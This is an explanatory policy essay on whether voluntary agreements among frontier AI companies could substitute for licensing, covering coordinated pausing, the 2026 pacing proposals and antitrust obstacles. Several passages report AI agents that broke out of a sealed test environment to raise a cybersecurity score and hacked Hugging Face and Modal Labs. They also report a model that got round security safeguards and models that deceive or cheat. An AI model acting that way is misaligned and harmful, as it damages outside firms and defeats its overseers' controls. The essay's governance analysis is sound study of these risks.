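# Voluntary agreements that act as a licensing system for frontier AI

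## What a licence does, and what an agreement would have to replace

A licensing system for frontier AI would forbid companies to train or release the most capable AI models without official permission. At the end of 2026, the United States has no statute that does this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Leaders and staff of the main AI companies have also publicly asked for ways to slow the field down. Could agreements among companies, which a government may permit or encourage but does not require, serve the same purpose as a licence? An arrangement that tries to do this can be called a pseudo-licensing regime, in which companies seek clearance before training or release although no statute obliges them to.

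A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, so the threshold rises with every advance. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders among US developers. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models, as are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Few companies build these models because the work is expensive. In a training run, a very large number of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, using a huge body of text and other data. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reckoned that governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world. A group that small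 could plausibly negotiate together, which is one reason an agreement is worth considering.

Release comes later, when the developer opens the finished model to the public through a chatbot, sells access to other businesses, or publishes the weights for anyone to download and run.

### Permission to train and permission to release

Most licensing of dangerous products works at the point of sale. A drug company may develop a compound and test it under supervision, but it cannot market the drug until a regulator approves it. A release licence for AI would work the same way, with the advantage that the examiner would have a finished model to test.

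*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argued that a release licence alone may not be enough. Thieves can steal a model's weights before its release. Companies use models internally, and hire outside workers to test them, well before releasing them. Some models may never go on sale, because the owner earns more by selling inventions made with them. The paper's examples include the language model LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023 and which users had posted on several websites within a week.

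Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a more recent and worse case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, had broken out of the sealed system where the test was running. They got online and hacked at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The damage happened during testing, which a licence to release a model does not cover.

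Permission at the development stage is less common but has precedents. Anderljung and colleagues point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before they may fly, and to the US programme under which laboratories holding certain pathogens and toxins must register and submit to inspection. Nuclear power may be the closest match. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that a reactor's developer needs a permit from the regulator to build it and a separate licence to operate it.

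Training licences are difficult because the regulator must judge a model that does not exist yet, and developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Regulators therefore use a proxy, the amount of computation ("compute") that the developer plans to use. Belfield in 2024 took 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as the emerging threshold. For a training run above that threshold, the developer might have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, covering expected capabilities, security and testing plans. Belfield suggests that such runs might eventually need approval in advance, as some biological experiments and rocket launches do.

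An agreement involves the same choice. If companies promise only not to release dangerous models, they can still train any model and use it internally. If they promise not to train dangerous models, they give up much more, and they do so based on a forecast of the danger.

### Six functions in one permission

A licence performs six functions, and a voluntary regime has to replace each of them. The most detailed blueprint for licensing AI is *Certified Safe* (2024), which is modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft.

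Somebody must first define whom the rules cover. The *Certified Safe* scheme covers any developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Somebody must then set the standard. In the same scheme, the regulator and the developer draw up a list of requirements for lawful release while training goes on under observation, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.

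The next step is to examine the applicant, and the history of drug regulation shows why it matters who does this. In 1937 the US firm S.E. Massengill had its own control laboratory check a new liquid form of an infection drug for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The drug passed, and the company shipped 633 crates. Nobody tested it for toxicity until patients had started to die. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and it killed more than a hundred people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

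Deciding is separate from examining, because a regulator can have excellent test results but no power to refuse a licence. The 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. In the AI scheme, the regulator decides whether to authorise training and later whether to certify the model for release.

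The regulator monitors developers after release. The release certificate imposes continuing safety and security duties, and Anderljung and colleagues would have developers repeat their risk assessments whenever important new information about a model's abilities emerges. Finally, the regulator must be able to punish developers who break the conditions, through fines or the withdrawal of their licences, and exclude those who never applied. Belfield proposes denying companies that ignore the system the large concentrations of advanced chips needed for a frontier training run.

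The table lists each function of a licence alongside what a voluntary regime could offer. A signatory is a company that has joined the agreement, and an outsider is a capable developer that has not. A trigger is an agreed event, such as a dangerous test result, that obliges signatories to stop or slow down.

| Function | Under a licensing law | Voluntary substitute | How good a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
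| Defining whom the rules cover | A legal threshold, such as training compute | The companies that choose to sign | Good for signatories, useless for outsiders |
| Setting the standard | The regulator writes requirements and can raise them | Shared safety limits, or each company's own published policy | Fair, with a risk that the bar is low |
| Examining the applicant | The regulator runs or verifies the tests | Internal teams, hired auditors, government testers whom the company invites in | Fair, if the testers get real access |
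| Deciding | The regulator can refuse, and the company must wait | The company applies the trigger to itself, or signatories hand the decision to an outside panel | **Weak** |
| Monitoring afterwards | Reports and inspections backed by legal powers | Reports and inspections by consent | Middling |
| Punishing or excluding | Fines, withdrawal of the licence, denial of chips | Bad publicity, contractual penalties, refusal of supply by chip and cloud companies that join | **Weakest** |

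The ratings are a judgement, and they rest on a distinction between lack of knowledge and lack of authority.

Standards and tests are hard to develop mainly because the science is immature, and a statute would not change that. *Certified Safe* lists five main obstacles to a licensing system, including writing a complete list of requirements, designing experiments that reliably demonstrate each one, and the chance that a compute threshold fails to separate safe models from dangerous ones. A regulator would face all of these, as would companies writing an agreement. The companies may even have an advantage, because they employ many of the people who understand the models, and they can amend a private agreement faster than Congress can amend a law. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour government intervention, warn that premature rules could lock in the wrong requirements and that regulation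 can increase the power of established firms.

There is still reason to worry about standards that companies write for themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington policy institute CSIS, compared nine sets of rules for frontier developers, including state bills, the European Union's code of practice and two texts that the companies had shaped or written. The two industry texts were the least demanding. One of them, a proposal by Anthropic, was the only framework of the nine without measures to protect the model's weights from theft. CSIS attributes this pattern more to a preference for flexibility than to a wish to skimp on safety. That may be right, but the requirements are weaker either way.

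Authority is harder to replace. Under an agreement, a company that gets an alarming test result may have to block its own release, despite a large investment in the model and an approaching launch date. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the September accord as "police yourselves". An outside panel with the power to block a release would be a much better substitute, but the companies would have to create it and keep obeying it.

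An agreement is even weaker at exclusion, because it binds only those who sign it. A licensing law applies to careful and reckless companies alike, and the reckless ones are arguably the reason for having the law. A company also gains more from staying out of an agreement as the signatories slow down. Chip suppliers could in principle close some of this gap by refusing to sell to companies that haven't signed, but that means persuading another set of companies to turn away paying customers.

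Anderljung and colleagues similarly concluded in 2023 that voluntary certification could build the institutions that formal regulation would later need, but would probably be insufficient by itself.

### Where the idea came from

Both halves of the present debate, the licence and the agreed slowdown, date from a few weeks in the spring of 2023.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The request was narrower than is often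 thought. It covered neither AI research in general nor products already on the market, as the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

The letter also quoted OpenAI's earlier statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used. The signatories wrote that this point had arrived. No lab paused. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure. The letter had named nobody to verify a pause, and it had proposed no consequence for ignoring the request other than government action.

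On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023).

Six days later Altman and two co-founders published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The post mentions licences only to ask that less capable models be spared such "burdensome mechanisms", though people sometimes remember it as a call for licences. It proposed an international authority for the most capable systems that could inspect and audit them and restrict their deployment. It also suggested an early form of pseudo-licensing, in which companies might begin by voluntarily adopting some of what such an agency would one day require.

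They also suggested a collective agreement to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. The agreement would have "the backing power of a new organization", so they were not relying on goodwill. They proposed to limit capability, whereas the earlier OpenAI statement had referred to compute. An inspector can count chips and hours while a training run is in progress, but capability can be measured only by testing a model that already exists, at least in part, and the companies would first have to agree on a scale for it.

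That enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when Altman told the Senate that the country needed regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while lighter ones built around a duty to publish a safety policy became law in California and New York. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. OpenAI's position has meanwhile moved partway back towards its earlier one. In November 2025 it urged the frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles, and in 2026 it wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

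### Why nobody slows down alone

The usual explanation for why AI company leaders don't slow down, even if they are worried, is a collective action problem. Suppose every lab would rather they all went slowly than all raced. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the frontier advances almost as fast as before. If the others do slow down, a lab has even more reason to press ahead, because it could easily take the lead. Each company can reason this way without malice, and the race continues even though they would all prefer to avoid it.

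People at the companies describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026 staff and leaders of several labs, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a short statement on the pace of AI development, which did not ask for a pause. In The Decoder's paraphrase, they wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own. Fortune (2026) quoted their complaint that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

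A licensing law deals with this problem, at least inside one country, by requiring every company to get a licence before it can proceed, so no company has to trust another. A voluntary agreement has to create that trust, and whether it can depends on how durable and enforceable it is.

Durability is whether companies still keep the agreement after a change of chief executive or president, or after a rival's breakthrough has raised the potential rewards. Government measures can also be short-lived if they aren't statutes. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI after taking office. A statute is harder to undo because repealing it takes another act of Congress.

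An agreement is enforceable if somebody can both detect a breach and penalise it. If inspectors find a breach but can't penalise it, the only result is publicity. Even a heavy penalty won't deter anyone who expects to go undetected.

Enforceability and durability are separate properties. A six-month pause with inspectors in the data centres and large sums held as security would be highly enforceable but short-lived. A general promise to develop AI responsibly might last for decades, mostly because nobody could prove that a company had broken it. A statute does not guarantee either property in full. The first obstacle that *Certified Safe* lists for its own licensing scheme is that a company could secretly use an unapproved model internally. The fair comparison for a voluntary regime is therefore a licensing law as it would actually operate, with limited staff and imperfect tests.

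## The terms of an agreement to slow or stop training

Companies that make their own agreement to slow or stop training have to write the definitions, thresholds and procedures that a licensing statute would contain. They need to settle at least five things: which companies the agreement binds, what it limits, what triggers a hold, what ends the hold, and who decides whether the conditions for starting or ending it have been met.

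The list of companies covered by the agreement will go out of date, though it looks easy to write because so few companies can train a frontier model. A company that was well behind when the others signed can catch up while their training is paused, and by then it has good reason not to join. The agreement also has to cover subsidiaries and partners, or a signatory could move a paused training run to an affiliate.

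It is harder to choose what to limit. There are four main candidates, shown here with an invented example of each.

| Limit on | Example of a term | When somebody can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Before and during the run | Better methods get more capability from the same compute |
| Capability | No model that can carry out a major cyberattack unaided | After tests on a partly or fully trained model | The dangerous model already exists when the test finds it |
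| Automated AI research | No use of a new model to improve its successors for 90 days | Only by watching internal use | Safety research and capability research overlap |
| Rate of improvement | No more than an agreed gain per year on a shared scale | By comparing successive models | The companies must first agree on the scale |

A fixed limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then in three years the limit will allow a model that would take eight times that much compute today. A limit on capability is closer to what people worry about. An agreement can combine the two by using compute to decide which training runs need testing and stopping runs based on the test results.

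### Pausing when a model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), worked out a scheme that relies on capability tests. Developers had begun to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and Alaga and Schuett asked what a developer should do on finding one. Their answer was a coordinated pause, meaning a halt or slowdown that several developers undertake on the same conditions. The scheme has five steps:

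1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of these evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

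A model "fails" here by succeeding at something dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network.

The third step is the main difference from a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A safety framework may require a company to stop when its own model becomes too dangerous, but its rivals can carry on and take the lead. Under the scheme, one company's bad result stops everyone doing the same kind of work. There is also a technical reason to stop everyone, which is that the leading labs train similar models in similar ways, so a capability that appears in one lab will probably soon appear in the others.

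The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 would have started immediately, regardless of any test results. The pause Alaga and Schuett propose starts only when a danger is found, and lasts as long as it takes to deal with it. Companies can keep training while their models pass the tests, which should make the scheme easier for them to accept. But if the tests miss a dangerous capability, the scheme won't lead to a pause.

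Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme for pausing. In the weakest, pausing is entirely voluntary and developers face only public pressure. In the next, developers agree with one another in advance to pause under certain conditions. In a stronger version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree to pause if any model fails. In the last, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

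The legal duty comes close to a licensing law. The pausing agreement and the shared auditor are both forms of pseudo-licensing, and the auditor looks better. With one auditor, every company faces the same tests, so none can pass by choosing easier ones. Companies can also show the auditor results that they would never show a competitor. But a mistake by the auditor affects every signatory. Alaga and Schuett considered coordinated pausing promising but warned of practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law.

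### A model that crosses the trigger in mid-training

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording of an agreement matters. Suppose companies A, B, C and D have agreed that if a model shows a dangerous cyber capability, its developer will pause training and the others will pause similar work until adequate safeguards are in place. They have also agreed on a test of 100 hacking tasks, in which 20 successes count as dangerous. When Company A is 60% of the way through a training run, it tests a checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model), which completes 23 of the tasks.

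Company A may first dispute that the model has failed. It runs the test again and gets 18. Neither result is surprising, because a score on 100 tasks is partly luck. A model with a true success rate of 18% has about a one in three chance of scoring 20 or more on a single run, and a model with a true rate of 22% will score below 20 more than a quarter of the time. So the agreement has to specify how many times to run the test, whether one bad result is enough, and how hard the testers should try to get a high score from the model. A model with good software tools and several attempts at each task will score higher than the same model without them, and Company A will prefer the lower score.

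A similar dispute has already arisen over a threshold that one company set for itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the July break-in at Hugging Face may have crossed the line that OpenAI's own policies call "critical", at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it could build better controls. The company did not confirm whether the episode had reached that level. It did deactivate and encrypt the unreleased research model involved and restrict researchers' access to it. These were real precautions, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had taken them because the threshold had been reached, and they could not make the company say.

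Once A accepts that the trigger has fired, it has to decide what to pause. If it stops only the training run, its staff can keep using the checkpoint inside the company. That may still be dangerous, since the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. If it stops all work on the model, researchers cannot study the danger, which is the purpose of the pause. Further training to make the model safer is a borderline case, because it may also make the model more capable. The agreement could list the permitted activities, such as safety tests in a sealed system, and forbid everything else.

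The word "similar" causes more trouble when A notifies the others. Company B is a quarter of the way through a run of about the same size. C is training a smaller model that gets much more practice at programming. D finished a comparable model last month and is about to release it. On a narrow reading, only B has to do anything, and it can argue that it need not stop until its model gets as far as A's. On a broad reading, all three must stop, even though D's model might pass the test. To apply the word sensibly, the companies would need to know what gave A's model its hacking ability. A may not know, and if it does, it would not want to tell its competitors. A more workable rule might require every signatory to run the same test on its most capable model within two weeks and put a hold on any model that fails.

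Ending the hold is probably the hardest part. Six weeks later, A has trained its model to refuse hacking requests, and the score has dropped from 23 to 4. The model may still be able to hack but refuse to do it. That could be acceptable if A keeps the weights secure and monitors how customers use the model, but a thief who stole the weights could train the refusals away. "Adequate safeguards" could therefore mean different things for resuming training, internal use and release.

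The companies also have conflicting interests in when the hold ends. Company A wants to resume training, while a competitor that has fallen behind may want the hold to last. If A decides for itself, the hold may end too early, and if every signatory has to consent, any rival can prolong it. A shared auditor would be a better judge than A or its rivals, but the agreement would still need a default in case the auditor does not decide in time. Under a licensing law, a company cannot go ahead without permission. Companies writing their own agreement may well prefer that training be allowed to resume unless the auditor objects.

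### What the companies proposed in 2026

The proposals of 2026 are much less specific than this. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pausing AI development from "pacing" it, which means choosing how fast it should go, and complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. He wants advocates to work out mechanisms now because he thinks policymakers in a hurry will otherwise adopt a flawed one.

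The Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, offered to pause if others verifiably did the same. This was a narrower promise than one to stop on its own, which Anthropic had made and then dropped in February 2026. Downes (2026), in a note on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports the company's explanation that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That is a fair point about competition, but such an offer requires nothing of a company until somebody defines "verifiably" and enough rivals accept, so a company can make it sincerely and never have to act on it.

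The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, also left the terms undefined, naming no trigger, limit or decision-maker. It began with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to an archived copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). The number passed 1,200 within a day. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

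According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. The company's own position, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that the time had come to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI was contributing more and more to the design of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents, equally out of control, could cause a catastrophe. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that an extra year or two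 would now be valuable because researchers could study models that really do deceive and cheat.

Under the pacing Amodei described, companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan has three steps, and government has a different role in each.

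The first step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and Amodei called on governments to require the other companies to follow.

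Amodei's second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This part comes closest to pseudo-licensing. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He did not specify a rate, and "unchecked" could mean without outside evaluation, without enough safety work, or without human involvement.

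In the third step, democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones, above all China. According to ABC News, Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. The most feasible would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

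The third step matters because Amodei saw a limit to the second. If US companies slow down by more than their lead over China, he wrote, Chinese projects will overtake them. He later estimated that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. So an agreement among companies in democracies could provide at best about one year of the one to two he hoped for, and any more would need China's cooperation.

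### What the other leaders endorsed

Three rivals replied within nine hours. Their replies, as recorded in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), were more limited than the single agreement to slow down that press coverage tended to report.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, posted a link to the essay with the words "Dario is right." He didn't say which part he meant, and he promised nothing on behalf of his company.

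Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In the full post, reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. He did not commit to a common limit on the rate of progress. According to ABC News, he later welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of anything OpenAI does alone, such as admitting evaluators, but competitors may still need legal permission to agree to limit their progress, which was the difficulty Amodei had raised.

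Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said that the essay pointed towards the right path but that "the details need working through". His remarks did not commit Google to evaluators or to a slower pace.

Altman was the only one of the three to promise anything specific, and his promise covered only the first step. This falls well short of an agreement to slow down, but the exchange still led to a lawsuit. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

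### From a general plan to thresholds

Both companies did slow down somewhat that autumn. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, and the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic alone decides whether it has met this condition for ending the delay. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei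 called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it may continue safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

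A waiting period limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 such cycles a year, however fast the research goes, while a 90-day wait allows at most four. Training a new generation of models still takes months, so a 14-day wait probably makes little difference now, but it would matter if self-improvement became extremely fast. Even a long wait doesn't limit how much better each new model can be, and researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

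*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced these steps, also outlines a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as a release. Embedded evaluators and a waiting period would become compulsory. A model that reached a capability threshold without matching gains in safety could not be trained further or deployed.

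This amounts to a proposal for a licensing law, since an outsider could refuse permission. In the same essay, Amodei described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His view of a pause seems at odds with the Anthropic Institute's conditional offer. The two are consistent if the company doubts that its rivals will ever meet the condition, but then the offer isn't worth much.

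Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay for OpenAI that day, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They referred to perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity ordinarily measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower number is better.

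Developers can measure perplexity continuously during training, which is a great advantage for an agreement. But two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what they can do after further training, and perplexity does not directly measure whether a model can design a pathogen or deceive its testers. Signatories could perhaps use it to decide when to run the dangerous-capability tests. Downes (2026), in a note on *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a reasonable complaint about "evolving limits", because a limit that companies can raise whenever they reach it does not restrain them. But it is too harsh on the requirement to demonstrate safeguards, which would stop a company that could not meet it.

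Others think the approach is too modest. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If that failed, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. The disagreement with Amodei is mainly about how long the safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, a modest slowdown among US companies could provide a good part of that time. If the research takes a decade, such an agreement would be useful mostly as a first step towards a treaty.

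### Should the industry set its own pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation, even when its leaders mean well. He grants that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial incentives are making the danger worse. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The proposals would require other companies to adopt practices that Anthropic already has, and that Anthropic could revise when they got in its way.

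The argument is most concrete about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors and that they are backed by the threat of severe fines. Evaluators at an AI company would depend on its continued consent. They would also work beside people who earn far more. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the staff around them would eventually apply for those jobs. If the industry's own funders paid them similar salaries, they would hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

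The best reply to concerns about industry control is that Amodei does not propose to make it permanent. In September he asked governments to require evaluators, and the November framework would let government or licensed testers block training. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to Lotz. Until Congress passes such a law, each company will set its own pace privately unless there is an industry agreement. Outside evaluators can at least make the facts public. In November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times.

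That answers Karpf on whether companies should begin before there is a law, but not on who should decide when a hold ends, because METR could only publish its finding, not stop a training run. Anthropic also went ahead with its share sale in November, so it now has public shareholders to satisfy whenever it considers a delay. The companies could meet part of the objection by letting evaluators decide when to lift a hold and paying them from a common fund, on contracts that no single signatory can cancel. None of the three replies to Amodei in September offered to give up that decision.

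## Antitrust law and government permission to coordinate

Even if the leading AI companies agreed on every term of a pause, US antitrust law might forbid them to carry it out. Antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to compete less, and a pause would be an agreement to compete less on how fast their products improve. Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). An antitrust waiver is an official assurance or exemption that lets competitors coordinate without liability for restraining trade. Some waivers would defeat nearly any lawsuit, while others are only statements that the current government does not plan to sue.

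### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts have long read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The section also requires an agreement between separate parties, so a company that slows its AI development entirely by its own decision does not violate it.

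Courts have two main ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the rule of reason, which applies to most agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against any benefits to it. This usually takes years and a good deal of economic evidence. But some agreements, such as price fixing among competitors, are illegal per se. Once the plaintiff proves that the competitors made such an agreement, the competitors lose, even if the price was fair or their motives were good.

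Courts treat agreements to limit output like price fixing because the effect is much the same. If all the oil producers in a region agree to pump 10% less, the price goes up even if they never discuss it. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause would take the same form, since rivals would be promising one another not to build or launch products. If a court classed the pause as an output restriction, it would not consider how dangerous the models were.

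Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that output limits among competitors are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law". The NCAA, which governs US college sports, had capped the number of football games that each college could show on television. The Court applied the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, because colleges can't play football without agreeing on some things, such as the rules of the game. The Court still struck down the cap because it raised prices and reduced the number of televised games without making the sport any better.

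AI companies could therefore argue that a market in safe frontier models needs some joint rules too. This argument would be hard to win, because a college can't play a football game by itself, whereas AI companies have been building and selling models for years without any joint limits.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a problem for voluntary agreements between AI companies. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Even under the rule of reason, courts consider only how an agreement affects competition, and leave Congress to decide whether competition is too dangerous in a particular industry. Amodei's case for pacing is that commercial competition pushes companies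 to build powerful systems faster than they can make them safe, which is legally close to the engineers' argument.

The engineers' ban covered every project, whether or not a low bid would have made it dangerous, while an agreement of the kind that Alaga and Schuett proposed would restrain companies only after a model had failed a test. Felstead notes that the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction, so a court might view a monitored pause more favorably. A careless engineer's client at least chose the engineer, but nobody chooses to have someone else's AI agents break into their network. However, a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out how a court would rule. Successful private plaintiffs collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the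 agreement.

### The more binding the pause, the better the evidence

According to Felstead, the legal risk depends mostly on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. The risk is much higher if the companies formally promise one another to pause, since a court might apply the per se rule.

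An arrangement in which each company separately hires the same auditor falls in between. It is easier to defend because the companies make no promises to each other. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so the arrangement functions much like a direct agreement. Courts have treated arrangements with this structure as hub-and-spoke conspiracies. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, even though it had signed a separate contract with each of them.

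The terms that would make a pause work would also prove that the companies had an agreement. Suppose Company A notifies B, C and D that its model has failed the hacking test, and all three put their own models on hold. The notices and replies would be evidence, as would the inspectors' reports confirming that everyone stopped and any clause that penalises a company for restarting early. Plaintiffs in an ordinary cartel case often have to infer a secret deal from price movements, whereas a well-drafted pause would be set out in a signed document.

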